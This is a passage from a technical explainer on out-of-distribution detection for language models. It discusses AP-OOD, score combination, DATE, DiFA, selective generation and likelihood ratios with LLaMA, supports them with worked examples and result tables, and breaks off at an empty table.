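$$(\bar{z} - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\bar{z} - \mu) = \sum_{j=1}^{D}\big(w_j^{\top}\bar{z} - w_j^{\top}\mu\big)^2, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_j w_j^{\top}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average token embedding of a text, $\mu$ is its mean over the ID texts, and $D$ is the number of dimensions. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the vectors are $w_1 = (0.5, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 2)$. For the point (0, 2), they contribute $0^2$ and $4^2$, which gives the same distance of 16.

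AP-OOD learns $M$ such vectors and also uses each one as a query. Let the columns of $Z$ be the token embeddings of a text, and let $\tilde{Z}$ contain all token embeddings from the ID training texts. The squared distance is

$$d^2(Z) = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(w_j^{\top} Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta Z^{\top} w_j) - w_j^{\top}\tilde{Z}\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta \tilde{Z}^{\top} w_j)\Big)^2$$

The first softmax gives more weight to tokens in the text that match query $w_j$. The second does the same across the whole training corpus and produces a prototype, which is a weighted average of the tokens relevant to that query. The score is large when the text's relevant tokens differ from the prototype.

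In the toy case, take the query $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$. The two tokens of an ID text have products of 2 and −2 with the query. Attention favours the first, so the pooled value is 1.93 rather than 0. The corpus prototype has the same value, and the distance is 0. Both tokens of an OOD text have a product of 0, so the pooled value is 0 and the squared distance is $1.93^2 = 3.7$. (In their own toy experiment, Hofmann and colleagues match tokens to the query by Euclidean distance, which works better in two dimensions.)

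The language model remains frozen, and only the queries change in training. With $N$ ID texts, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d^2(Z_i) - \sum_{j=1}^{M}\log \lVert w_j\rVert^2$$

The first term makes ID texts lie close to the prototypes. Without the second term, setting every query to zero would be a perfect but useless solution. The full method also allows several queries per direction, which share one softmax over all tokens and queries.

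At $\beta = 0$ every token has the same weight. If the texts also have equal lengths and $M = D$, the formula has the form of the Mahalanobis distance of the average embedding, but training does not necessarily produce the usual $\Sigma^{-1}$. At $\beta = 0$, each query's loss is lowest in the direction where the ID averages vary least, so nothing makes different queries cover different directions. This may be why AP-OOD with $\beta = 0$ had an FPR95 of 58.6% on summarisation inputs, compared with 39.7% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

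When $N'$ outliers are available, AP-OOD treats $e^{-d^2}$ as the probability that a text is ID and trains with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N + N'}\Big[\sum_{\text{ID}} d^2(Z_i) - \lambda \sum_{\text{outliers}} \log\big(1 - e^{-d^2(Z_i)}\big)\Big]$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an outlier at $d^2 = 0.1$ contributes 2.35 to the bracket, while one at $d^2 = 3$ contributes only 0.05. Training therefore focuses on outliers that still look normal. This term also keeps the queries from shrinking to zero, because every outlier would then have zero distance and infinite loss.

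### Results on summarisation and translation

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on the BBC articles in the XSUM dataset. The table shows FPR95 on the model's inputs when the training loss includes no outliers. Deep SVDD, the best baseline on average, trains a network to map normal data into a small sphere and scores new texts by their distance from the sphere's centre.

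| Method | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit posts | Dialogues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, average embedding | 92.2% | 64.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 39.7% |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2% | 36.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 27.8% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

The average fell from 27.84% to 4.67%, and nearly all of the improvement came from better detection of news from other publishers. Reddit posts and dialogues were already easy to detect. The experiment shows that averaging can hide a background shift between two kinds of news, even though Avg-Avg detects other background shifts well.

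AP-OOD helped much less with English-to-French translation. On the translation model's outputs, it reduced average FPR95 from 77.08% for perplexity, the best baseline by this measure, to 70.37%. A detector that accepts 70% of outliers is of little use on its own. AP-OOD was not always the best method either. On translations of the Koran, its FPR95 was 80.5%, compared with 55.0% for entropy. (In the abstract on the conference website, Hofmann and colleagues give slightly different averages: 27.77% to 5.91% for summarisation and 75.19% to 68.13% for translation.)

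Perplexity competes with embedding methods in translation but not in summarisation. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the number of valid outputs. A source sentence has few valid translations, so high perplexity is more likely to indicate unfamiliar input. An article has many valid summaries, and the model is uncertain between them even when the article is familiar. This explains why perplexity does better on translation, but not why AP-OOD does so much worse there. The test collections may be part of the reason. One of the hardest contains news sentences from the same WMT15 translation collection as the training data, and AP-OOD accepted 94% of them.

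The results "without outliers" also depend on outliers indirectly. Hofmann and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the number of queries by testing each setting on a validation set of outliers drawn from general web text. They describe AP-OOD as relatively insensitive to $\beta$ between 0.25 and 2, but on summarisation inputs the average FPR95 rose from 4.0% to 18.2% over this range. A developer with only ID texts would have no direct way to find a good value of $\beta$.

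More outliers in training improved detection on average. With 10,000 web texts as outliers, FPR95 on summarisation inputs fell to 0.11%, compared with 0.67% for the best alternative trained on the same outliers. On translation outputs, 100,000 outliers reduced average FPR95 from 70.4% to 51.3%, but the effect varied by domain. FPR95 fell from 80.5% to 13.7% on the Koran but rose from 62.3% to 80.5% on medical texts and from 88.2% to 97.2% on legal texts. These increases fit the first limitation Hofmann and colleagues state, that the boundary between ID and OOD depends on the chosen outliers and may not suit outliers that appear later.

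AP-OOD adds little computation. For 32 texts of 512 tokens, it took 6.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis distance and 28 milliseconds for the summariser's encoder. Generating the summaries took about 35 seconds, so rejecting unsuitable inputs before generation can save far more time than detection takes.

AP-OOD assigns a weight to every token, but these weights do not reliably identify odd words. When Hofmann and colleagues examined the weights for a few OOD summaries, they found it hard to trace the oddity to a single token or small group. They also caution that good results on a few datasets may not indicate a general ability to detect OOD text, since most possible outliers remain untested. With large language models, the training data are often secret and so broad that it is unclear what should count as OOD.

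## Combining token scores with sequence scores

Pooling can only use information in the token scores or embeddings. A detector can also combine the pooled score with a separate sequence score, such as a classifier's confidence. This should help most when each score detects out-of-distribution texts that the other misses.

### Two scores with different weaknesses

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues compared two such scores. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on ID text and scored texts by its perplexity, which ranks them in the same order as average surprise per token. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which is about the same size, as a classifier and scored texts by its maximum softmax probability.

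In 12 of their 14 dataset pairs, the shift is mainly a background shift. Six of these pairs use review datasets (SST-2, IMDB and Yelp, which has reviews of businesses). The other six use datasets of sentence pairs, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other (SNLI, MNLI and RTE). For the remaining two pairs, they withhold classes, 36 of 41 news categories in one and 10 of DBpedia's 14 kinds of Wikipedia entry in the other. The table shows AUROC for some of the pairs.

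| ID text | OOD text | Shift | Perplexity | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | background | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| IMDB | Yelp | background | 77.9% | 67.1% |
| SNLI | RTE | background | 94.6% | 78.7% |
| MNLI | RTE | background | 68.0% | 76.5% |
| 5 news categories | the other 36 | semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| 4 kinds of Wikipedia entry | the other 10 | semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% |

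Perplexity did better than the maximum-softmax score on 11 of the 12 background pairs, averaging 87.9% against 67.4%. It also did better in all 20 comparisons between genres within MNLI, such as fiction and telephone conversations, where the maximum-softmax score never exceeded 59.2%.

The evidence on semantic shift is more limited. The classifier had the higher AUROC on both pairs, but on the Wikipedia entries perplexity had the lower false-alarm rate when the threshold caught 95% of the outliers. Which method works better for which kind of shift may also depend on model size. With larger models, the classifier did much better at telling Yelp reviews from IMDB reviews, perhaps because it had learned some background features too.

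Both scores perform poorly on some texts. Arora and colleagues also tested them on MNLI sentence pairs that other researchers had altered to expose weaknesses in models. On pairs with "and true is true" appended five times, perplexity had an AUROC of 19.6%, because repetition is easy for language models to predict. The maximum-softmax score was close to guessing, at 51.6%. With one misspelt word per pair, the AUROCs were 43.9% for perplexity and 57.7% for maximum softmax. Adding the two scores would not detect such texts reliably.

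### When a sum helps

Suppose a score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both ID and OOD texts, and its mean is higher in OOD texts by $d$, which we call the separation. The AUROC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Adding two independent scores with separations $d_1$ and $d_2$ adds their separations, but the standard deviation grows only from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$. Measured in its own standard deviations, the sum therefore has a separation of $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$. If both separations are 1.5, this is 2.12, which gives an AUROC of 93%, compared with 86% for either score alone. If the scores have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}$, so the gain shrinks as $\rho$ increases.

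| Separations | Correlation | Better score alone | Equal sum | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 | 86% | 93% | 93% |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.8 | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| 2 and 0.5 | 0 | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| 2 and 0.5 | 0.8 | 92% | 82% | 97% |

In the third row, an equal sum is worse than the better score alone because the weaker score adds more noise than signal. For independent scores, an equal sum helps only if the weaker score's separation is more than $\sqrt{2} - 1$ (about 41%) of the stronger score's.

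Unequal weights avoid this loss. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the separation of the weighted sum is

$$\frac{w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}} \;\le\; \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2}$$

The bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, with equality when $w_1/w_2 = d_1/d_2$, so each score's weight should be proportional to its separation. If the separations are 2 and 0.5, the weights are 4 to 1 and the combined separation is 2.06. AUROC rises from 92.1% with the stronger score alone to 92.8%, so adding a weak score with the right weight does no harm but helps only slightly. No other way of combining the scores does better in this model, because the weighted sum equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between the OOD and ID densities.

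For correlated scores, the best weights are proportional to $d_1 - \rho d_2$ and $d_2 - \rho d_1$. In the last row of the table they are 1.6 and −1.1, so the detector should subtract the weaker score. The weaker score mostly reflects variation that the two scores share, so subtracting it removes some of this variation from the stronger score. Likelihood ratios work the same way when they subtract a token's surprise under a background model.

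These weights depend on the outliers, which a developer usually doesn't have. The AUROCs that Arora and colleagues report convert to separations of 3.1 for perplexity and 0.3 for the classifier when Yelp reviews are the outliers for SST-2. When the outliers are the withheld news categories, the separations are 0.4 for perplexity and 1.1 for the classifier. The best weights would favour perplexity by about 12 to 1 in the first case and the classifier by about 3 to 1 in the second.

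If most outliers raise only one of the scores, a detector could instead flag a text when either score is extreme. To keep the total false alarm rate at 5%, each of two independent scores then needs a stricter threshold that only 2.5% of ID texts exceed. The table shows the share of outliers each rule would catch.

| Rule | One score shifted by 2 | Both scores shifted by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A shifted score alone | 64% | 44% |
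| Equal sum | 41% | 68% |
| Either score extreme | 53% | 54% |

The sum is clearly better when both scores rise. The either-score rule is safer when only one does and nobody knows in advance which one it will be. (Choosing the unshifted score would catch only 5% of the outliers.)

### Putting scores on the same scale

The calculations assume that both scores have the same spread, but real scores rarely do. The score with the larger spread dominates a raw sum, and the same problem occurs when a detector averages distances from different layers.

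Dividing each score by its standard deviation on ID texts gives the scores the same spread, but their distributions can still differ in shape. A value three standard deviations above the mean may be extremely rare for one score and fairly common for another with a long upper tail. Ranks and tail probabilities avoid this problem because they depend only on order.

The percentile rank of a text is $100R/N$, where $R$ is its position in a list of $N$ texts sorted from the lowest score to the highest. The tail probability is the approximate share of normal scores that are at least as high as the new one. With a reference set of $n$ normal scores, of which $n_{\ge}$ are at least as high, it is

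$$p = \frac{1 + n_{\ge}}{1 + n}, \qquad e = -\log p$$

The value $e$, which can be called tail evidence, grows as the score becomes rarer among normal texts.

The two methods can rank the same texts differently. Suppose there are 1,000 reference texts. Text A has higher surprise than 999 of them, but its embedding distance is at the median. Text B exceeds 800 of them on both scores. The percentile ranks add up to about 150 for A and 160 for B, so B looks more unusual. The tail evidence is $6.2 + 0.7 = 6.9$ for A and $1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2$ for B, which makes A look far more unusual. Tail evidence is better for finding texts that are extreme on one score, while percentile ranks are better for finding texts that are somewhat unusual on several.

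The size of the reference set also caps tail evidence. With 1,000 reference scores, $e$ cannot exceed 6.9, so every text that scores above the highest reference gets the same value. Neither method finds the best weights, so after matching the scales, the developer still has to decide how much each score should count.

### A token task and a sequence task in training

*DATE* (Manolache, Brad and Burceanu, 2021) combines the token and sequence levels in training instead of in the final score. It trains a detector on unlabeled ID text. It uses a fixed set of 50 patterns, each marking half the positions in a text. For each training text, it picks one pattern and replaces the words at the marked positions with random words from the vocabulary.

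With a pattern that marks the second and fifth positions, "please cancel my card today" might become "please purple my card seven". A small transformer then has two tasks. For each token, it predicts whether the word is original or a replacement. For the whole sequence, it predicts which of the 50 patterns produced the changes. If $m_t$ is 1 for replaced tokens and 0 for original ones, and $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted text, the loss is

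$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(m_t \mid \tilde{x}) \;-\; \mu \log p(m \mid \tilde{x})$$

with $\lambda = 50$ and $\mu = 100$. The paper's version also has a term for training a network that proposes replacement words, but random words worked slightly better.

At test time, the model reads the uncorrupted text, and only the token predictions count:

$$s(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(\text{original} \mid x, t)$$

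A model trained only on sports news should be less certain that the words of a political report are original, so the report gets a higher score. (The paper uses the opposite sign.) A score from the sequence task would require 50 corrupted versions of each text, while the token score requires only one pass. DATE therefore uses a mean-pooled token score, even though its training includes a sequence task.

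Manolache and colleagues tested the parts of DATE's design on AG News, treating each of its four topics in turn as ID data and the other three as outliers. The last row shows results for an adaptation of ELECTRA, the pretraining method that DATE's token task comes from.

| Training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Both tasks, 50 patterns | 90.0% |
| Token task only | 89.4% |
| Sequence task only | 85.9% |
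| Both tasks, 10 patterns | 89.2% |
| Both tasks, 5 patterns | 87.5% |
| Token task only, unlimited patterns, 15% of tokens replaced | 84.6% |

Adding the sequence task to the token task gained only 0.6 percentage points. The standard deviation across the four topics was about 4 points, but this mostly reflects how hard each topic is, so it doesn't show whether the 0.6-point gain is noise. Using both tasks with 5 or 10 patterns was worse than using the token task alone with 50 patterns. Most of the lead over ELECTRA must come from the way DATE corrupts the text, because the token task alone accounts for 4.8 of the 5.4 points. The sequence-only result is hard to compare with the others because the score depends on token predictions, which that version never trains.

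A better argument for the sequence task is that it makes training more stable. With the token task alone, AUROC sometimes peaked early in training and then fell steeply, while with both tasks it stayed level or rose. Developers who have no outliers to test on cannot measure AUROC during training, so they cannot stop at the peak. This makes the sequence task more useful than its average gain suggests.

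The choice of token score mattered much more than the choice of tasks. Replacing the probability of "original" with the larger of the two probabilities lowered AUROC from 90.0% to 72.4%, probably because a token that the model confidently classifies as a replacement then scores as high as a normal one.

DATE was the best method in the original comparison, 13.5 percentage points ahead of a neural method called CVDD on 20 Newsgroups. In his master's thesis, Manolache (2021), in *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text*, adds a newer competitor, mSVDD, and gives the lead as 4.7 points. (The averages in the thesis's own table differ by 5.1.)

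### Perplexity and distance as predictors of quality

Ren and colleagues, whose summariser returned "All images are copyrighted" for CNN articles, add a token-based score to a separate sequence score. They use the combined score for selective generation, in which a system shows an output only if it is likely to be good. This task differs from detecting OOD inputs because a system may summarise an unfamiliar article well or a familiar one badly.

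The token-based score is the perplexity of the output. The sequence score is a relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance from general text:

$$s_{\text{RMD}}(z) = s_{\text{Maha}}(z) - s_{\text{Maha},0}(z)$$

Here $z$ is the average token embedding of the input or the output. The second distance uses the mean and covariance of a broad background collection, such as web text, instead of the training data. A text gets a high score if it is far from the training data but close to the background collection, and a moderate score if it is far from both.

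For detection alone, the distance works well without perplexity. With BBC articles as ID data, the perplexity of the summaries had an AUROC of 42.4% on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which means that summaries of the unfamiliar articles usually had lower perplexity. The relative distance of the summaries reached 95.8%. On the input articles, subtracting the background distance raised AUROC from 65.1% to 82.8%.

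Ren and colleagues predict output quality by adding the percentile ranks of perplexity and relative distance. They evaluate each score with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of all output pairs that the score puts in the right order of quality minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship, and 0.3 means that 65% of pairs are in the right order if there are no ties.

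People rated 100 generated summaries from each of four collections: BBC articles, news from CNN and the Daily Mail, Reddit posts and dialogues. BLEURT, a trained metric, scored the quality of the translations. "Mixed" means ID and OOD texts together.

| Score | Summaries, ID | Summaries, mixed | Translations, ID | Translations, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
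| Distance of input | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Distance of output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity + distance of input | 0.186 | 0.358 | 0.321 | 0.361 |
| Perplexity + distance of output | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

On mixed data, the combination clearly beat either score alone. For summaries, it raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 65% with perplexity to about 71%. On familiar BBC articles, it did not help, and adding the distance of the input reduced $\tau$ from 0.256 to 0.186. Within these articles, distance barely predicts quality, but the combination gives it the same weight as the stronger score.

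Distance probably works on mixed summaries because it separates collections whose average quality differs. Perplexity can still rank summaries within a familiar collection, but its $\tau$ fell to 0.068 on the dialogues. When the system withheld the outputs with the worst combined scores, summaries of Reddit posts and dialogues went first. It withheld almost no summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news until it was withholding more than 30% of all outputs.

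Legal texts show most clearly why quality and familiarity need separate treatment. They came from a different source than the translation model's training data, but the model translated them best, and they were the last to be withheld under the combined score. The relative distance of the inputs failed to detect them as out-of-distribution, with an AUROC of 38.9%. Almost half of their distinct words also occurred in the training data, more than for any other collection.

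Ren and colleagues also fitted the weights by linear regression, using automatic quality scores for a random tenth of the data. This raised $\tau$ on mixed summaries only from 0.415 to 0.422 and slightly lowered it on mixed translations, so equal weights were good enough. The percentile ranks depend on the other texts in the list, so a deployed system would need a stored reference list to rank each new text against. The mix of texts in that list could change the relative influence of the two scores.

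### Two token scores and a learned pooling rule

DiFA, the method by Qian and colleagues, fuses two scores for each token and then learns how to pool the results. One of the two, the form score, is meant to catch misspellings, odd punctuation and local grammatical errors. To compute it, DiFA describes each token with 16 numbers and takes their Mahalanobis distance from those of normal tokens. Ten of the numbers, such as the word's length and its share of digits, come from the characters. The other six compare the word's embedding with those of its neighbours.

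The semantic score should catch a well-formed word that does not fit its context. An encoder compresses the BERT embeddings of normal text, and a teacher network learns to reconstruct them. A smaller student network then learns to copy the teacher's output. The score adds the teacher's reconstruction error to the difference between the two networks' outputs. The difference helps because a capable teacher may reconstruct even an odd word well, while the student has learned to copy the teacher only on normal text.

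DiFA converts both scores into tail evidence, using normal training tokens as the reference, and fuses them as follows:

$$s_t = \alpha_t\, e_t^{\text{sem}} + (1 - \alpha_t)\, e_t^{\text{form}} + \beta_t \sqrt{e_t^{\text{sem}}\, e_t^{\text{form}}}$$

A small network computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, both between 0 and 1, for each token. The last term gives extra weight to tokens that look unusual in both respects.

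Suppose the misspelling "recieve" has form evidence of 6.2 and semantic evidence of 1.2. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, its fused score is $0.24 + 4.96 + 1.36 = 6.6$. For "yellow" in "Cancel my card as soon as yellow", suppose the form evidence is 0.7 and the semantic evidence is 6.9. The same weights would give a score of only 3.0, but raising $\alpha$ to 0.9 would give 7.4. The fusion therefore works well only if the network gives more weight to the more reliable kind of evidence in each case.

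The network learns this from artificial anomalies, because no real ones are available in training. Qian and colleagues alter the characters of normal words, replace the words' embeddings, or do both. The weights may therefore work better on these alterations than on real errors.

To score the whole text, DiFA computes four pooled values: the maximum, the top-$k$ average, log-sum-exp and an adaptive average. A second small network receives these four values and five other features, including the mean token score and the text's length. It outputs four weights $\pi_m$ that sum to 1, and the final score is

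$$S(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{4} \pi_m(x)\, S_m(x)$$

The weights can change from text to text, so the rule can adapt to whether a text has one odd token or many. This network also learns from artificial anomalies, some of which alter several words at once.

The tests use the same three datasets as TokenCore and SIM. The first table shows AUROC and AUPR for single words, in percent.

| Token score | Gibberish | Criticism in reviews | Grammatical errors | Average |
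|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic only | 98.6 / 26.0 | 90.8 / 24.8 | 57.5 / 3.4 | 82.3 / 18.1 |
| Form only | 95.0 / 13.0 | 78.9 / 38.8 | 94.4 / 25.1 | 89.4 / 25.6 |
| Fused | 99.2 / 45.8 | 89.1 / 46.8 | 87.4 / 11.6 | 91.9 / 34.7 |

Fusion had the best average on both measures, but it beat both single scores on AUROC only on gibberish. On grammatical errors, fusion lowered AUROC from 94.4% to 87.4% and cut AUPR by more than half. The semantic score was hardly better than guessing on these errors, and the network evidently still gave it weight. On reviews, fusion slightly lowered AUROC but considerably raised AUPR, which matters more when odd words are rare.

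The ablation does not include a plain sum of the two tail-evidence values, so it does not show whether the learned weights are useful. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, a plain sum would reach about 90% on grammatical errors and 93% on reviews, both higher than DiFA. The real scores may be correlated, which would lower these estimates, but a comparison with fixed weights is still needed.

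The form score, a Mahalanobis distance over 16 numbers, had a higher average AUROC by itself than TokenCore (71.5%) or SIM (81.8%) had in their own papers, which is perhaps more surprising than the gain from fusion. The comparison with neighbouring words probably contributes to this result, because misspellings alone cannot explain it. In one example of a grammatical error, "a social issues", the odd word "issues" is spelt correctly.

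The second table applies different pooling rules to the same fused token scores and shows AUROC and AUPR for whole texts.

| Pooling rule | Gibberish | Criticism in reviews | Grammatical errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 79.7 / 36.3 | 93.3 / 43.2 | 75.8 / 33.5 | 83.0 / 37.7 |
| Maximum | 89.5 / 48.4 | 97.1 / 88.0 | 70.6 / 29.8 | 85.7 / 55.4 |
| Top-$k$ | 87.1 / 45.6 | 97.3 / 81.6 | 76.9 / 35.4 | 87.1 / 54.2 |
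| Learned | 90.7 / 52.4 | 97.8 / 88.9 | 73.1 / 37.9 | 87.2 / 59.7 |

The learned rule and top-$k$ are practically tied on average AUROC, since a lead of 0.1 percentage points is too small to be meaningful on datasets of this size. The learned rule improves AUPR more, by 5.5 points over top-$k$ and 4.3 over the maximum, and has the highest AUPR on every dataset. On grammatical errors, however, top-$k$ and even the mean have a higher AUROC. A developer who wants a simple rule would lose little by using top-$k$.

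### The sum that these studies leave untested

DATE, DiFA, TokenCore and SIM compute their text scores entirely from token scores, and Hofmann and colleagues' AP-OOD pools token embeddings. GNOME combines two scores, but both are distances for whole texts. Among these methods, only Ren and colleagues' adds a score based on token probabilities to a separate sequence score, and it does so to predict quality.

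None of these papers tests the sum of perplexity and classifier confidence as a detector. Arora and colleagues recommend hybrid methods when both kinds of shift occur, but do not build one. Their AUROCs can be used to estimate roughly how well an equally weighted sum would perform if the two scores were independent, normally distributed and on the same scale.

| ID text; OOD text | Perplexity | Maximum softmax | Equal sum (estimate) |
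|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2; Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | 95.6% |
| SNLI; RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | 95.5% |
| 5 news categories; the other 36 | 60.2% | 78.9% | 77.4% |
| 4 kinds of Wikipedia entry; the other 10 | 75.4% | 88.8% | 91.1% |
| Average of all 14 pairs | 85.0% | 69.7% | 86.6% |
| Lowest of all 14 pairs | 60.2% | 45.1% | 70.5% |

The sum would beat both single scores on only six of the 14 pairs, and its average would be just 1.6 percentage points above perplexity's. Its main advantage would be a much better worst case, which is useful when the type of shift is unknown. Any correlation between the scores would probably reduce these gains. The sum's lead over perplexity would probably be larger if more of the pairs were semantic shifts, since 12 of the 14 are of the kind that perplexity already detects well.

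## Detection with large language models

A detector compares new text with familiar text. For a large language model, it isn't obvious which text should count as familiar, because developers pretrain the model on much of the web, then usually train it to follow instructions, and often fine-tune it again for a particular task.

### Three reference distributions

"In-distribution" can mean similar to the pretraining text, to the fine-tuning data, or to the inputs that a deployer wants to accept. Suppose a school offers a homework helper fine-tuned on maths problems, and a pupil asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my asthma inhaler?" The question is almost certainly ID relative to the pretraining text, because the web has many such questions. It is OOD relative to the fine-tuning data, which contain only maths, and relative to the school's accepted inputs, which don't include requests for medical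 advice. A question about Tudor kings is also OOD relative to the fine-tuning data, but the school may want to accept it.

Pretraining text is the hardest reference to use. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) points out that even public training corpora are too large to compute statistics on, and that a small sample could be biased. Pretraining text is probably also the least useful reference, since a deployer rarely needs to know whether similar text exists somewhere on the web. The tests below use one of the other two references, even when the language model stays frozen.

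### Distance from the task's texts

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, at sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. They represented each text by the embedding of its last token, because only that embedding can reflect the whole text in this kind of model. They applied the Mahalanobis and cosine scores, using held-out ID texts from the task as the reference.

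Every frozen model detected outliers from other collections nearly perfectly. With film reviews or newsgroup posts as ID data, AUROC was at least 99.0% and FPR95 at most 0.9% for both scores. This matches what Uppaal and colleagues found with the much smaller RoBERTa.

Withheld classes were harder to detect. The table shows the cosine score's AUROC and FPR95, in percent, on CLINC-150 requests with half of the intents in each domain withheld.

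| Model | Banking | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, frozen | 89.1 / 58.7 | 88.7 / 73.8 |
| 13B, frozen | 90.3 / 51.4 | 92.2 / 73.0 |
| 30B, frozen | 91.0 / 42.4 | 92.8 / 52.3 |
| 65B, frozen | 95.6 / 20.0 | 97.6 / 7.6 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 96.4 / 14.7 | 97.8 / 4.9 |

Larger models did better, but fine-tuning the smallest model helped more than making it nine times as large. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large reached an AUROC of only 79.3% on the banking requests. It often misclassified questions such as "what are my bills this month" as questions about an account balance. LLaMA usually got these right but still failed on "what is the balance on my bills".

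Unlike in the RoBERTa experiments, fine-tuning did little harm to the detection of text from other sources, where the fine-tuned 7B model still had an AUROC of at least 99.3%. Liu, Zhan and colleagues trained the model to write the label as text, using LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. When they replaced the text output with a classification layer, the distance scores got worse during training, as they had with RoBERTa. The training objective therefore seems to matter as well as the model's size, but they compared the two objectives on only one dataset.

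They attribute the cosine score's success to the spread of the embeddings. The average cosine similarity between two CLINC-150 requests was 0.47 in LLaMA-7B and 0.999 in RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings all point in nearly the same direction. This can't be the whole explanation, because a ranking depends only on which similarities are higher, however small the differences. The cosine score of a frozen RoBERTa-large still reached 99.8% on newsgroup posts.

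The cosine score also needs very little data. With one example per class for fine-tuning and one for reference, its AUROC was at least 90.5% in all four tests. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell to 50%, because a covariance matrix needs more than one text per class. Compressing the model can make detection worse. Storing the frozen 7B model's weights in 8 bits instead of 32 lowered the cosine score's AUROC on film reviews from 99.0% to 96.0%.

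### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues needs a background model, which they trained on corrupted text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the pretrained base model instead:

$$s(x) = \log \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}$$

Suppose fine-tuning on maths lowers the average surprise per token from 2.5 to 1.5 for a 40-token maths problem, and raises it from 3.0 to 3.2 for the 12-token ibuprofen question. The maths problem scores $40 \times (1.5 - 2.5) = -40$ and the question scores $12 \times (3.2 - 3.0) = 2.4$. The question is rated more unusual because fine-tuning did not make it easier to predict, although it is quite normal text under the base model. The ratio therefore measures familiarity relative to the fine-tuning data.

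In theory, the best score is the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density. Nobody knows the OOD density, so Zhang and colleagues assume that outliers are distributed like human language in general, and the base model approximates that distribution. Using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that every string of characters is an equally likely outlier.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. With newsgroup posts as ID data, the likelihood ratio between the fine-tuned and original models had an AUROC of at least 99.5% on film reviews and on sentence pairs. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.8% on SST-2 sentences with the 7B Llama model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the sentences being much shorter than the posts. But that is almost perfect separation in the wrong direction, so length alone nearly separates the two datasets. The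 ratio may also benefit from the difference in length. If fine-tuning lowers surprise by 0.5 per token on newsgroup posts, a 300-token post scores −150, which a 10-token sentence could hardly match.

Requests to digital assistants are a better test, because their ID and OOD texts are more alike. The table shows AUROC. The method in the last row also uses the intent labels.

| Method | ROSTD, written outliers | SNIPS, two withheld intents | CLINC-150, unsupported requests |
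|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, Llama 2 7B | 96.0% | 91.2% | 82.1% |
| Ratio, Llama 2 7B | 99.4% | 99.3% | 91.7% |
| Ratio, Llama 2 13B | 99.4% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Gangal and colleagues | 98.1% | 95.5% | 88.3% |
| Mahalanobis with labels | 99.8% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

The ratio clearly improves on likelihood here, but it may not need such large models. The 13B model did no better than the 7B one on two of the three datasets. The distilled model of Wu and colleagues did about as well on ROSTD and CLINC-150 without a background model, although the data splits may differ.

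The ratio can miss garbled text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on normal messages and used spam as outliers. The ratio raised AUROC from 72.1% to 99.1% on the Enron emails but lowered it from 96.0% to 86.6% on text messages. Spammers often misspell words deliberately to avoid filters, and the ratio largely cancels the effect of such words, as it did for the rare surname. It would also largely cancel the effect of the misspelling in "please cnacxl my card".

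Short questions cause another problem. MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on maths, responded to a question about whether the US has nuclear power plants by calculating the percentage of states that have them. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model answer first, then compute the ratio on the answer as well as the question. The table shows AUROC for MetaMath and for a model fine-tuned on law, with questions from two general collections, SQuAD and BoolQ, as the outliers.

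| Ratio computed on | Maths; SQuAD | Maths; BoolQ | Law; SQuAD | Law; BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
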